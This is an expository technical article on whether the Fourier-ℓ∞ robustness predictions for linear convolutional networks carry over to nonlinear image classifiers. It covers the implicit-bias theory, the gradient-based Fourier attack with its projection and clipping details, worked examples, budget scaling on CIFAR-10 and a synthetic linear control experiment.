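# Empirical tests of Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness predictions on nonlinear convolutional networks

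## What the theory of linear convolutional networks predicts

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Neural network image classifiers mostly lack it. For nearly any image that such a network labels correctly, an attacker can compute a change too faint for a person to notice that makes the network output a different label. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images altered in this way. This improves robustness, but it requires searching for a harmful change at every training step and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

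Each layer of a convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. According to a theoretical result from 2021, a two-layer convolutional network with no nonlinear steps, trained by gradient descent, becomes as robust as any linear classifier can be, without extra measures to make it robust. This holds when the size of a change to the image is measured by its largest Fourier coefficient, which is roughly the strength of the strongest single wave pattern in the change.

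Convolutional networks used in practice are nonlinear, so experiments are needed to test whether they behave the same way as linear ones. Most of these experiments use MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Perturbations and their size

An image is a vector x of d numbers, one for each pixel (or for each pixel and colour channel). In the simplest case there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the classifier's output is the predicted label. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ for which the classifier assigns x + δ and x to different classes. Here "small" means that a chosen norm ‖δ‖ is at most the attacker's budget ε.

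Three norms on pixel values are common. The spatial ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in another. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, an ℓ2 norm of 0.28 and an ℓ1 norm of 7.84. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives 0.28 in all three norms.

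The Fourier-ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation after a change of coordinates. The discrete Fourier transform F rewrites a list of d numbers as a sum of d waves. Its coefficient at frequency k is

(Fx)[k] = (1/√d) · Σₚ x[p] · e^(−2πikp/d), with p running from 0 to d − 1.

The coefficient at frequency k is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles across the signal, and its angle, or phase, gives the wave's position. The coefficient at frequency 0 is the average pixel value multiplied by √d. The factor 1/√d makes F preserve lengths and inner products, so ⟨u, v⟩ = ⟨Fu, Fv⟩ for any two vectors. Most of what follows depends on this identity. Images require a two-dimensional transform, but nothing essential changes, and one dimension keeps the formulas short.

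The Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation, ‖Fδ‖∞, is the magnitude of its largest Fourier coefficient. It ranks the two MNIST perturbations above in the opposite order from the spatial ℓ∞ norm. Uniform brightening has only one nonzero coefficient, 28 × 0.01 = 0.28, at frequency 0. The one-pixel change has a coefficient of magnitude 0.28/28 = 0.01 at each of the 784 frequencies. A Fourier-ℓ∞ budget therefore allows larger changes when they are concentrated in a few pixels than when they form a regular pattern across the whole image.

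### Why convolution treats each frequency separately

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks simple enough to analyse completely. The input x passes through convolution layers, each with one filter as long as the input itself, and then through a final linear layer that produces a single number. There is no nonlinearity anywhere. With one convolution layer, whose filter is w₁, the intermediate signal is

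h[p] = (1/√d) · Σ_q w₁[q] · x[(p + q) mod d],

and the output is ⟨h, w₂⟩, where w₂ holds the weights of the final layer. The "mod d" makes the convolution circular: a filter that runs off one end of the signal re-enters at the other.

Every step is linear, so the network computes ⟨w, x⟩ for a single weight vector w that depends on w₁ and w₂. The two layers can produce any w, so the convolutional network can represent exactly the same classifiers as a linear classifier that stores w directly. Only the path that training takes through these classifiers can differ.

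To see how it differs, take the Fourier transform of h. Substituting m = p + q in the double sum pulls the filter and the input apart:

(Fh)[k] = (Fx)[k] · conj((Fw₁)[k]),

where conj denotes the complex conjugate. The sliding sum over pixels has become one multiplication at each frequency, with no mixing between frequencies. Because F preserves inner products, the output ⟨h, w₂⟩ equals the sum over k of (Fh)[k] · conj((Fw₂)[k]). Comparing this with ⟨w, x⟩ gives the spectrum of the combined weights:

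(Fw)[k] = (Fw₁)[k] · (Fw₂)[k].

With L layers, the right-hand side is a product of L factors. Each layer mixes different pixels, but in Fourier coordinates the network splits into d separate channels, each of which multiplies its input by one factor per layer.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector w labels every example correctly. This is nearly always true when there are more pixels than examples, and infinitely many weight vectors then label the data correctly. Training minimises a loss such as the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩) over the examples. No finite w brings this sum to zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening w indefinitely, and outcomes differ in the direction in which w grows.

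Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. Earlier work had shown that when gradient descent is applied directly to w, the direction of w converges to that of the hard-margin support vector machine, the vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every example. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that fully connected linear networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, reach the same direction at any depth if they have one output.

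Convolutional networks reach a different one. For a linear convolutional network with L layers, counting the final linear layer, the limit direction is that of a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖Fw‖ with exponent 2/L, subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

The norm with exponent p is (Σₖ |(Fw)[k]|ᵖ)^(1/p). With two layers, p equals 1 and the norm is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. Minimizing it is a convex problem, so any stationary point is a global minimum. With three or more layers, p is less than 1 and the problem is not convex. The theorem then guarantees only a stationary point, where no small permitted move lowers the objective to first order, and this point may not be a global minimum.

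A short argument motivates the exponent 2/L. Gradient descent on the layers of such a network tends towards solutions in which the total squared size of all the layer weights is small for the margin they achieve. If two factors multiply to give the coefficient (Fw)[k], the sum of their squared magnitudes is smallest when each has magnitude |(Fw)[k]|^(1/2). That minimum is 2|(Fw)[k]|, and summing over frequencies gives twice the ℓ1 norm of Fw. With L factors, the minimum per frequency is L|(Fw)[k]|^(2/L). This is not a proof, because a stationary point in the layer weights need not be one in w. Gunasekar and colleagues supplied the missing step with a direct argument about the path of gradient descent.

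Minimising an ℓ1 norm favours vectors with many zeros, and for two-layer networks the optimality conditions show where those zeros fall. The conditions involve a sum of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, each multiplied by its label and a suitable non-negative factor. The Fourier transform of this sum has magnitude at most 1 at every frequency, and the trained weights' Fourier coefficients can be nonzero only at frequencies where the magnitude equals 1.

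All this holds under a list of conditions:

- The filters are as wide as the input, the convolution is circular, each layer has one filter, and the network has one output.
- The loss is exponential and the steps are small enough. The authors expected the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, to behave alike.
- The loss actually falls to zero, and the weights settle into a direction that separates the data.
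- The gradient of the loss with respect to w also settles into a direction, and so do the phases of the coefficients of w.
- The dataset and the starting weights avoid an exceptional set of measure zero.

Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, weakened the convergence assumptions. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and replaced the assumption that training succeeds with a condition on the starting weights that can be checked before training. At every frequency, each earlier layer must start larger in magnitude than the last layer by some fixed amount. Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the others at random satisfies this condition with probability 1. They still assumed that the gradient with respect to w converges in direction, and in a revised version of the paper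 they withdrew an earlier claim to have removed that assumption too. For two layers and a single training example, their proof needs no convergence assumption.

### From small norms to robustness

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) uses an elementary calculation about linear classifiers, taken from the literature on robust optimisation, to connect the results on implicit bias to adversarial robustness.

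Take a linear classifier w and an example x with label y that it labels correctly, so that y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. After a perturbation the quantity becomes y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩. The attacker wants the second term as negative as possible within the budget. How negative it can get depends on the dual norm of w, defined as

‖w‖\* = the largest value of |⟨w, δ⟩| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

With budget ε the attacker can lower the output by ε‖w‖\* and no more. The example keeps its label as long as y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖\*, and the robust radius, the budget at which the classifier first fails, is

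radius = y⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖\*.

A classifier's robustness on a whole training set is the smallest of these radii. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes neither the predictions nor the radii, so we can rescale w until the smallest value of yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is 1. The smallest radius is then 1/‖w‖\*. A maximally robust classifier labels every training point correctly under the largest possible budget. Finding one is therefore equivalent to minimizing the dual norm ‖w‖\* subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

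Each attack norm has a dual norm, which measures how much damage the attack can do for given weights w. An attacker limited to ε in spatial ℓ∞ moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, and the damage is ε times the sum of |w[p]|, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. An attacker limited in ℓ1 does best to put the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest |w[p]|, so the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

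Every implicit bias towards a small norm thus becomes a robustness guarantee for the partner norm. Faghri and colleagues listed three cases for training w directly. Gradient descent minimises the ℓ2 norm and gives maximal robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, minimises the ℓ1 norm and gives maximal robustness to spatial ℓ∞ perturbations. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient, minimises the ℓ∞ norm and gives maximal robustness to ℓ1 perturbations. (One passage in the 2021 paper credits coordinate descent with the ℓ2 case as well, a slip that Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, corrects.)

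For the convolutional network, the relevant norm is the Fourier ℓ1 norm, which is the dual of the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. Since F preserves inner products, ⟨w, δ⟩ = ⟨Fw, Fδ⟩. If each Fourier coefficient of δ can have magnitude at most 1, an attacker maximizes this inner product by using magnitude 1 at every frequency k and matching the phase of (Fw)[k]. The maximum is Σₖ |(Fw)[k]|, the Fourier ℓ1 norm of w. This calculation also gives the worst perturbation explicitly, and the attack used in the experiments is based on it.

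The attacker chooses complex Fourier coefficients, but the resulting image perturbation must be real. The weights w are real, so their coefficients at frequencies k and d − k are complex conjugates. The aligned perturbation has the same symmetry, so its inverse transform is real.

Putting the two halves together gives Corollary 2 of Faghri and colleagues. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network, under the conditions of the theorem, converges in direction to a classifier that solves

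maximise ε subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ + δ⟩ > 0 for every i and every δ with ‖Fδ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Training uses no adversarial examples and does not require choosing a perturbation budget in advance. The guarantee covers only the training points and does not establish how large the maximal ε is. If the two classes lie close together in Fourier-ℓ∞ distance, even the best linear classifier is fragile.

Faghri's thesis notes that, by the corollary, a perturbation can fool the network only if at least one of its Fourier coefficients has magnitude above the maximal radius. A change of size a to one pixel has magnitude a/√d at every frequency, so on a 784-pixel image it must be at least 28 times the radius to flip the label of a training point. Uniform brightening or darkening is concentrated at zero frequency, so it may succeed with a change per pixel of 1/28 of the radius.

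### A worked example with four pixels

A signal of length four shows the whole mechanism. Suppose the training set contains x = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with label +1 and −x with label −1. Both examples impose the same constraint on w, ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1. With d = 4, the transform divides sums by 2, and x is its own spectrum, since the coefficient at frequency 0 is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the other three are (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3.

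The following three weight vectors fit the data equally well. The flat weights (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) respond only to average brightness, the single-pixel weights (1, 0, 0, 0) use only the first pixel, and the proportional weights (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) are a rescaled copy of x. All three give an output of 1 for x and −1 for −x, so they have the same margin before normalisation. Each radius is then 1 divided by the dual norm of the weights.

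| Weights w | Spectrum Fw | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius | Spatial ℓ∞ radius | Spatial ℓ2 radius | Spatial ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Single-pixel (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.15 | 4/3 |

The most harmful Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation against the flat weights subtracts 1/2 from every pixel, which brings the output from 1 to 0. Its only non-zero Fourier coefficient has magnitude 1. Against the single-pixel weights, subtracting 1 from the first pixel is enough to do the same, and this perturbation has magnitude only 1/2 at each of the four frequencies. In spatial ℓ∞, these perturbations have sizes 1/2 and 1 respectively, so the ranking of the two classifiers flips between the columns.

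No classifier, linear or not, could exceed the largest value in each column. The perturbation −x moves the positive example to the origin, and +x moves the negative example there too. Once the budget reaches the norm of x, it allows both perturbations, and no classifier can give the origin both labels. The norm of x is 1 in both Fourier-ℓ∞ and spatial ℓ∞, about 1.15 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1.

The training method determines which row one gets. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to w always points along x, because both examples contribute to it in that direction, but each method uses it differently.

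- Gradient descent on w adds multiples of x at every step, so w lines up with x and the result is the proportional weights. Fully connected linear networks of any depth go to the same place, under the conditions of their theorem.
- Coordinate descent on w finds the largest gradient at the first pixel every time. Only that weight grows, which produces the single-pixel weights.
- Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network with a full-width filter produces the flat weights.

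The last case is a small example of the theorem. At each frequency k the network has two multipliers, and each grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other and to (Fx)[k]. Their growth is therefore exponential in τ, a measure of training time proportional to the accumulated gradient. The multipliers grow like e^τ at frequency 0 and like e^(τ/3) at the other three frequencies. The combined coefficients are products of two multipliers, so they grow like e^(2τ) and e^(2τ/3). As training continues, τ increases without limit, and the share of the combined coefficients at every frequency except 0 shrinks to zero. The single-example theorem of Yun and colleagues covers this case if the starting weights meet their condition. When gradient descent works on w directly, growth is additive, and the threefold difference in the data stays threefold in the weights.

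Sign gradient descent on w also reaches the flat weights, because all four entries of x are positive and so every weight moves by the same amount. It gets there by minimising the ℓ∞ norm, and its agreement with the convolutional network is a coincidence of this dataset. Maximal Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness means that no method does better, though another may do as well.

### Three expectations for nonlinear networks

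Gunasekar and colleagues did not expect their result to hold unchanged for networks with several parallel filters, pooling and nonlinear activations, but they anticipated a bias "at the very least related to" sparsity in frequency. They also noted that filters narrower than the input, which practical networks use, can alter the bias even in linear networks. The experiments on trained networks therefore test three different conjectures modelled on the linear case.

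The maximality prediction is that no other training method gives more Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness than standard training of a convolutional network. Corollary 2 states this for two-layer linear networks, where adversarial training, a different optimiser or an explicit penalty on the weights can at best match standard training on the training set. If the prediction is extended to nonlinear networks and test images, a single method that produces a network with a clearly larger Fourier-ℓ∞ radius would contradict it.

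The sparsity prediction is that a linear convolutional network's input weights w are concentrated on few frequencies. This follows from the ℓ1 objective, which makes the weights as concentrated, in the ℓ1 sense, as the training data allow. The theorem does not fix the number of frequencies. With few examples and many frequencies, many of the frequency weights are usually zero, as with the flat weights above, but some datasets allow no zeros. A nonlinear network has no single weight vector, so the natural substitute is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the image, which equals w for a linear network.

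The corollary compares classifiers under a fixed norm and shows that the convolutional network has the largest radius under Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations. It does not establish the ordering expectation, which is that a standard convolutional network withstands Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks better than spatial attacks of comparable budget. That expectation is a natural reading of a remark by Faghri and colleagues, who wrote that their results characterise the attacks that existing models "perform best against, as measured by maximal robustness". But it requires comparing norms for a fixed classifier, along a row of the table, and the theorem ranks only the entries within a column.

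The expectation holds only partly in the flat-weights row. The Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 1 is larger than the spatial ℓ∞ radius of 1/2, equal to the ℓ2 radius, and smaller than the ℓ1 radius of 2. A perturbation's largest Fourier coefficient never exceeds its Euclidean length, so every ℓ2 perturbation within budget ε is also allowed under a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget of ε. No classifier can therefore have a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius larger than its ℓ2 radius.

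The order can also reverse against spatial ℓ∞ attacks, even for a network that behaves exactly as the theorem predicts. Take the six signals (1, ±1, 0, 0), (1, 0, ±1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, ±1), all with label +1, and their negatives with label −1. The requirement ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for the positive signals forces the first weight to be at least 1 plus the largest magnitude among the other three. The Fourier ℓ1 norm of any w is at least twice its first weight, so the unique minimum is (1, 0, 0, 0), with norm 2. A two-layer linear convolutional network converges to this classifier, whose Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 1/2 is the largest any linear classifier can achieve on these data. Its spatial ℓ∞ radius is 1, twice as large, and its weight is spread evenly over all four frequencies.

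## The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack and what its budget allows

Testing these expectations on a trained network requires finding harmful perturbations whose Fourier coefficients each have magnitude at most ε, the budget. For a linear classifier, the duality argument shows that the worst perturbation has coefficients of magnitude ε, with phases set by the weights. For a nonlinear network, Faghri and colleagues replace the weights with the gradient of the loss and repeat the calculation as the image changes.

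### One step of the attack

The attack starts with an image x, its correct label, and a loss that increases as the network's prediction gets worse. Each step has five operations.

1. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. With two classes, g points along the input gradient or directly against it, depending on the label.
2. Take the Fourier transform, ĝ = Fg.
3. Replace every coefficient ĝ[k] by ε · ĝ[k]/|ĝ[k]|, which has the same phase but magnitude ε.
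4. Apply the inverse transform to turn these coefficients into changes of pixel values.
5. Add the changes to the image and go back to the first operation.

The third operation makes this a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about ⟨g, δ⟩, so the duality argument applies with g in place of w. Each frequency has its own limit of ε, and using less at one frequency does not allow more at another. The attacker therefore uses the full ε at every frequency, even where the gradient is small.

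The standard one-step attack in spatial ℓ∞ works the same way, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. For a complex number ĝ, the equivalent of the sign is ĝ/|ĝ|.

The two attacks change the image differently in the four-pixel example with proportional weights (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). For the image with label +1, the output is 1 and the loss rises as the output falls, so g is a positive multiple of −w. The spectrum of w is also (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), and the third operation turns all four coefficients into −ε. The inverse transform of these equal coefficients changes the first pixel by −2ε and leaves the others unchanged. The output falls by 3/4 × 2ε and reaches zero at ε = 2/3, the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius found earlier for these weights. The sign attack on pixels also brings the output to zero at ε = 2/3, but by darkening all four pixels equally.

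The gradient g is real, so its Fourier coefficients at frequencies k and d − k are complex conjugates, like those of the weights. Dividing each coefficient by its magnitude keeps the pairs conjugate, so the resulting pixel changes are also real. Rounding errors leave tiny imaginary parts, which Faghri and colleagues discard.

A few frequencies are their own partners. In one dimension these are frequency 0 and, when d is even, frequency d/2. In a 32 by 32 image channel, four of the 1,024 frequencies are self-paired, and the other 1,020 form 510 pairs. The self-paired coefficients must be real, so the attack sets each to +ε or −ε. One step therefore sets 510 phases and four signs, while a step of the sign attack on pixels sets 1,024 signs.

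### Staying within the budget

One step is enough against a linear classifier because the gradient points the same way at every image. A nonlinear network's gradient can change direction as the image changes, so the attack has to recalculate the gradient at each step. After m steps of size ε, a coefficient could grow to mε. The pseudocode in the 2021 paper has no line that prevents this. It also omits the factor ε from the third operation, although a workshop version of the paper and Faghri's thesis both include it.

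An appendix to the paper supplies the missing operation. It is a projection, which replaces a perturbation outside the budget by the nearest one inside it. The projection treats each coefficient separately:

- If |(Fδ)[k]| is at most ε, the coefficient stays as it is.
- If it is larger, the coefficient becomes ε · (Fδ)[k]/|(Fδ)[k]|.

Each coefficient is a point in the complex plane, and the allowed points form a disc of radius ε around zero. Projection moves any point outside the disc straight toward zero until it reaches the edge. Because F preserves length, moving every coefficient as little as possible also moves the image as little as possible, so the result is the nearest permitted perturbation. Both coefficients in a conjugate pair shrink by the same factor, so the image stays real.

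Faghri and colleagues built the attack into AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks for measuring robustness. They ran two forms of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. One form increases the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The other increases a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, divided by a measure of the scores' spread. In their sweep over many budgets, they ran each form for 20 steps from a single starting point. The perturbations they display have magnitude ε at almost every frequency, as expected if the attack uses its whole budget.

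The attack is exact for a linear classifier, but for a nonlinear network it is a search that can miss harmful perturbations. The robust accuracy measured with it is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The spatial attacks have the same limitation.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Attacks usually enforce this by clipping, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Clipping can only shrink the change to a pixel, so a perturbation within a spatial budget stays within it, but clipping can increase a Fourier coefficient and push the perturbation over a Fourier budget. For example, the perturbation (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2) of a four-pixel signal has Fourier coefficients (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2), so it just fits a budget of 1/2. If the third pixel is already black, clipping changes the perturbation to (1/2, 1/2, 0, 1/2). This raises the coefficient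 at frequency 0 to 3/4, which is 50% over the budget.

Faghri and colleagues do not mention clipping in their pseudocode or derivation, so it is unclear whether the attacked images are always valid and, if so, whether the perturbation is projected again after clipping. An attack without clipping can use pixel values outside the valid range, while some perturbations slightly exceed the stated budget if clipping is the last step. At the budgets used on CIFAR-10, clipping mostly affects pixels that are already nearly black or white, so the discrepancy is probably small for most photographs.

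### What the budget means in pixels

The size of the perturbations a given budget allows depends on how the transform is scaled. Faghri and colleagues define it with the factor 1/√d, and their proof needs that factor because it takes the inverse of F to be its conjugate transpose. Common software libraries omit the factor from the forward transform by default. On a 32 by 32 channel, this would make the coefficients 32 times as large, so the same nominal budget would allow perturbations only 1/32 of the size. The paper's illustrations agree with the written definition. Their caption gives ε = 8/255 and describes the perturbations as visible, but with the default scaling the root-mean-square change per pixel could not exceed a quarter of a grey level.

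The budget of 8/255, about 0.031, comes from the spatial ℓ∞ literature on CIFAR-10, where it lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. For one 32 by 32 channel, d is 1,024 and √d is 32, so the size of the change this budget allows depends heavily on the pattern.

A change of size a to a single pixel has magnitude a/32 at every frequency. The Fourier-ℓ∞ budget therefore allows a to be as large as 32ε, which is 256/255 or about 1.0, enough to turn any one pixel from black to white.

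A cosine wave of amplitude A has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, a conjugate pair, each of magnitude 1024A/(2 × 32) = 16A. Its amplitude can therefore be at most ε/16, or half a grey level. Each of the four self-paired frequencies has one coefficient instead of two, so the limit there is ε/32. One of these is frequency 0, which is uniform brightening. The other three are patterns that alternate between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next along rows, columns or both. Saving the image in whole grey levels would erase a uniform brightening of this size.

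The table gives the largest change that three norms allow at ε = 8/255, in grey levels.

| Change to one 32 by 32 channel | Fourier-ℓ∞ | Spatial ℓ∞ | Spatial ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 256 | 8 | 8 |
| Cosine wave (amplitude) | 0.5 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Uniform brightening | 0.25 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Root-mean-square change, any pattern | 8 | 8 | 0.25 |

The last row follows from the greatest Euclidean length each budget permits. That length is ε × √1024 = 32ε, whether all 1,024 Fourier coefficients have magnitude ε or all 1,024 pixels change by ε. For a colour image with a separate transform for each channel, both maxima rise to √3072 · ε, about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of the same ε is far stricter, since it allows a length of only ε. Fourier-ℓ∞ and spatial ℓ∞ attacks at equal ε therefore have the same maximum length, which gives some meaning to the "comparable budget" in the ordering expectation,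 although the budgets match only in length.

The set of perturbations that a budget allows is called a ball, whatever its shape, and the shapes of these two balls explain the other rows. The spatial ℓ∞ ball is a cube. Its corners are the points farthest from the centre, and uniform brightening by ε is one of them. Faghri and colleagues drew the Fourier-ℓ∞ ball for signals of three pixels, where it is a cylinder. The coefficient at frequency 0 is real and sets the cylinder's height, while the coefficients at frequencies 1 and 2 form a conjugate pair and give its circular cross-section. The cylinder's axis runs in the direction of uniform brightening, where the surface is only ε from the centre. The farthest points lie on the two circular rims, at a distance of √3 · ε, and include changes to a single pixel.

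For a 32 by 32 channel, the ball combines four intervals and 510 discs in the same way. Its volume is about 10^100 times that of the cube with the same ε, but in 1,024 dimensions, a cube with an ε only 25 per cent larger would have the same volume as the ball.

Most perturbations that the attack finds are neither single spikes nor single waves. When every coefficient has magnitude ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is exactly ε, or 8 grey levels, whatever the phases are. The phases determine where the changes fall. If the phases are unrelated, the result looks like noise, with roughly a third of the pixels changing by more than ε and perhaps three of the 1,024 by more than 3ε. If the phases line up at some position, the change is concentrated there. In the illustrations of Faghri and colleagues, the Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations gather around details of the main object, while those from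 the spatial ℓ∞ attack look like noise over the whole picture. The limits need not be equal across frequencies, and Faghri and colleagues also ran versions restricted to high or low frequencies.

### Perturbations of few pixels

The single-pixel calculation extends to any perturbation. Each Fourier coefficient is 1/√d times a sum of pixel changes, each multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1. The magnitude of a sum is at most the sum of the magnitudes, so for every k

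|(Fδ)[k]| ≤ (1/√d) · Σₚ |δ[p]|, and therefore ‖Fδ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁/√d.

A single-pixel change reaches this limit exactly. So does any perturbation that changes all pixels in the same direction, because its terms add without cancelling at frequency 0. On a 32 by 32 channel, every perturbation with a total absolute change of at most 32ε (about 1.0 for ε = 8/255) lies inside the Fourier-ℓ∞ ball.

This inequality contradicts a remark in the 2021 paper. To fool the linear network on a training image, a perturbation needs a Fourier coefficient above the maximal radius. Faghri and colleagues write that this condition "is satisfied for perturbations with small ℓ1 norm in the spatial domain", which they equate with changing only a few pixels. But a small ℓ1 norm makes every Fourier coefficient small. If ‖δ‖₁ is below √d times the radius, no coefficient can exceed the radius, so the corollary guarantees that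 the perturbation cannot fool the network.

Faghri's thesis rewords the passage to say that the condition holds for perturbations with a small ℓ0 norm, meaning few changed pixels, and "similarly" for ℓ1 perturbations because these tend to be sparse. It adds that perturbations that are sparse in space "can be dense in the Fourier domain". The new wording separates the number of changed pixels from the size of the change, but the conclusion still does not follow, because a small ℓ0 norm does not ensure that any Fourier coefficient is large. If s pixels each change by at most the full brightness range, the largest coefficient of a 32 by 32 channel is at most s/32. Ten pixels that change by the full range can therefore produce a coefficient about ten times a budget of 8/255 if their contributions add up at some frequency, while ten small enough changes stay within the budget.

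Density in the Fourier domain hinders the attacker here. A perturbation of Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂ must have at least one coefficient of magnitude ‖δ‖₂/√d or more, since d smaller ones could not make up that length. A single-pixel change has exactly this magnitude at every frequency, so it has the smallest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ norm for its length, and no perturbation stays within the guarantee at a greater length. Faghri and colleagues support their remark with an earlier observation that adversarial perturbations within spatial budgets concentrate in limited frequency bands. This fits the corollary, because concentration in frequency produces large coefficients, but a single-pixel change is spread evenly across all frequencies.

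The inequalities also convert a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius r into guarantees for the spatial norms. A classifier with radius r at some image withstands every perturbation of that image with

- ℓ1 norm below √d · r,
- ℓ2 norm below r,
- ℓ∞ norm below r/√d.

With r = 8/255 and d = 1,024, these limits are about 1.0 in ℓ1, 0.031 in ℓ2 and a quarter of a grey level in ℓ∞, which is a very weak guarantee. In the other direction, a classifier with ℓ2 radius ρ has a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius between ρ/√d and ρ. In the four-pixel example, the single-pixel weights reach the lower bound and the flat weights reach the upper one. Adversarial training that increases a network's ℓ2 radius therefore also raises the lower bound on its Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, but only by 1/√d times the gain in ℓ2 radius.

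### Waves of a single frequency

A cosine wave with an amplitude of ε = 8 grey levels fits within the usual spatial ℓ∞ budget, but its two Fourier coefficients each have magnitude 16ε, sixteen times a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget of ε. Waves this strong are far outside the set of perturbations that Corollary 2 covers, so a network with the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ radius may still be vulnerable to them.

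The sparsity prediction suggests that a spatial perturbation can change the output more than a Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation with the same ε. Suppose the weights of a linear convolutional network are concentrated on one conjugate pair of frequencies, with magnitude |(Fw)[k]| at each. The strongest Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation with budget ε changes the output by 2ε|(Fw)[k]|. A wave at the same frequency with amplitude ε and the right phase changes it by 32ε|(Fw)[k]|. The Fourier budget lets the attacker spread the perturbation over many frequencies, but this gains little when most of those frequencies barely affect the output. A spatial budget permits a strong wave at the one frequency that matters.

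Deep nonlinear networks can be sensitive to single-frequency waves. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) selected one damaging frequency for each of four convolutional networks and added the same wave to every CIFAR-10 image, changing no pixel by more than 10/255. The waves changed between 50.7 and 82.3 per cent of the predictions, compared with 5.0 to 8.1 per cent for random noise within the same limit. This does not conflict with the maximality prediction, because the waves' Fourier coefficients are about twenty times as large as a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. That budget does allow a single pixel to be brightened by the full range, which changed almost no predictions in any of their tests. On MNIST, waves of up to 30/255 changed fewer than 1 per cent of the predictions of three of the networks. They changed 90.2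 per cent of the fourth network's predictions, but random noise also changed 55.8 per cent of them.

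## The control experiment: linear networks on synthetic data

A nonlinear network could fall short of the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ radius because it is nonlinear, because the attack is faulty, or because the training was too short. Faghri and colleagues ran experiments that help separate these causes by training linear models on artificial data, where the main assumptions of Corollary 2 hold and a convex solver can compute the largest possible radius.

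### Data and measurement

Faghri and colleagues drew the training points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. Each point's label was the sign of its inner product with a random weight vector from the same distribution, so some linear classifier always separates the two classes. The ratio of dimensions to points varied from 1 to 32, which corresponds to between 100 and about three training points. They trained for 10,000 steps, tried 19 learning rates between 0.00001 and 50, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

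The synthetic Gaussian data have no preferred frequency. The transform F preserves length, so the Fourier coefficients all have the same expected squared magnitude. Photographs, by contrast, have most of their energy at low frequencies. The experiment therefore tests the theory of training but provides little evidence about images.

Faghri and colleagues used two methods to measure the largest budget at which a classifier still labels every training point correctly. The margin method applies the radius formula for linear classifiers to every training point and takes the smallest result. The attack method runs the attack at a series of budgets and takes the largest one at which no training point's label changes. The attack is exact for linear classifiers, so the two results should differ by no more than the spacing between budgets. The main plots use the attack method. Faghri's thesis explains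 this choice as a way to match common practice for nonlinear models, to which the formula does not apply.

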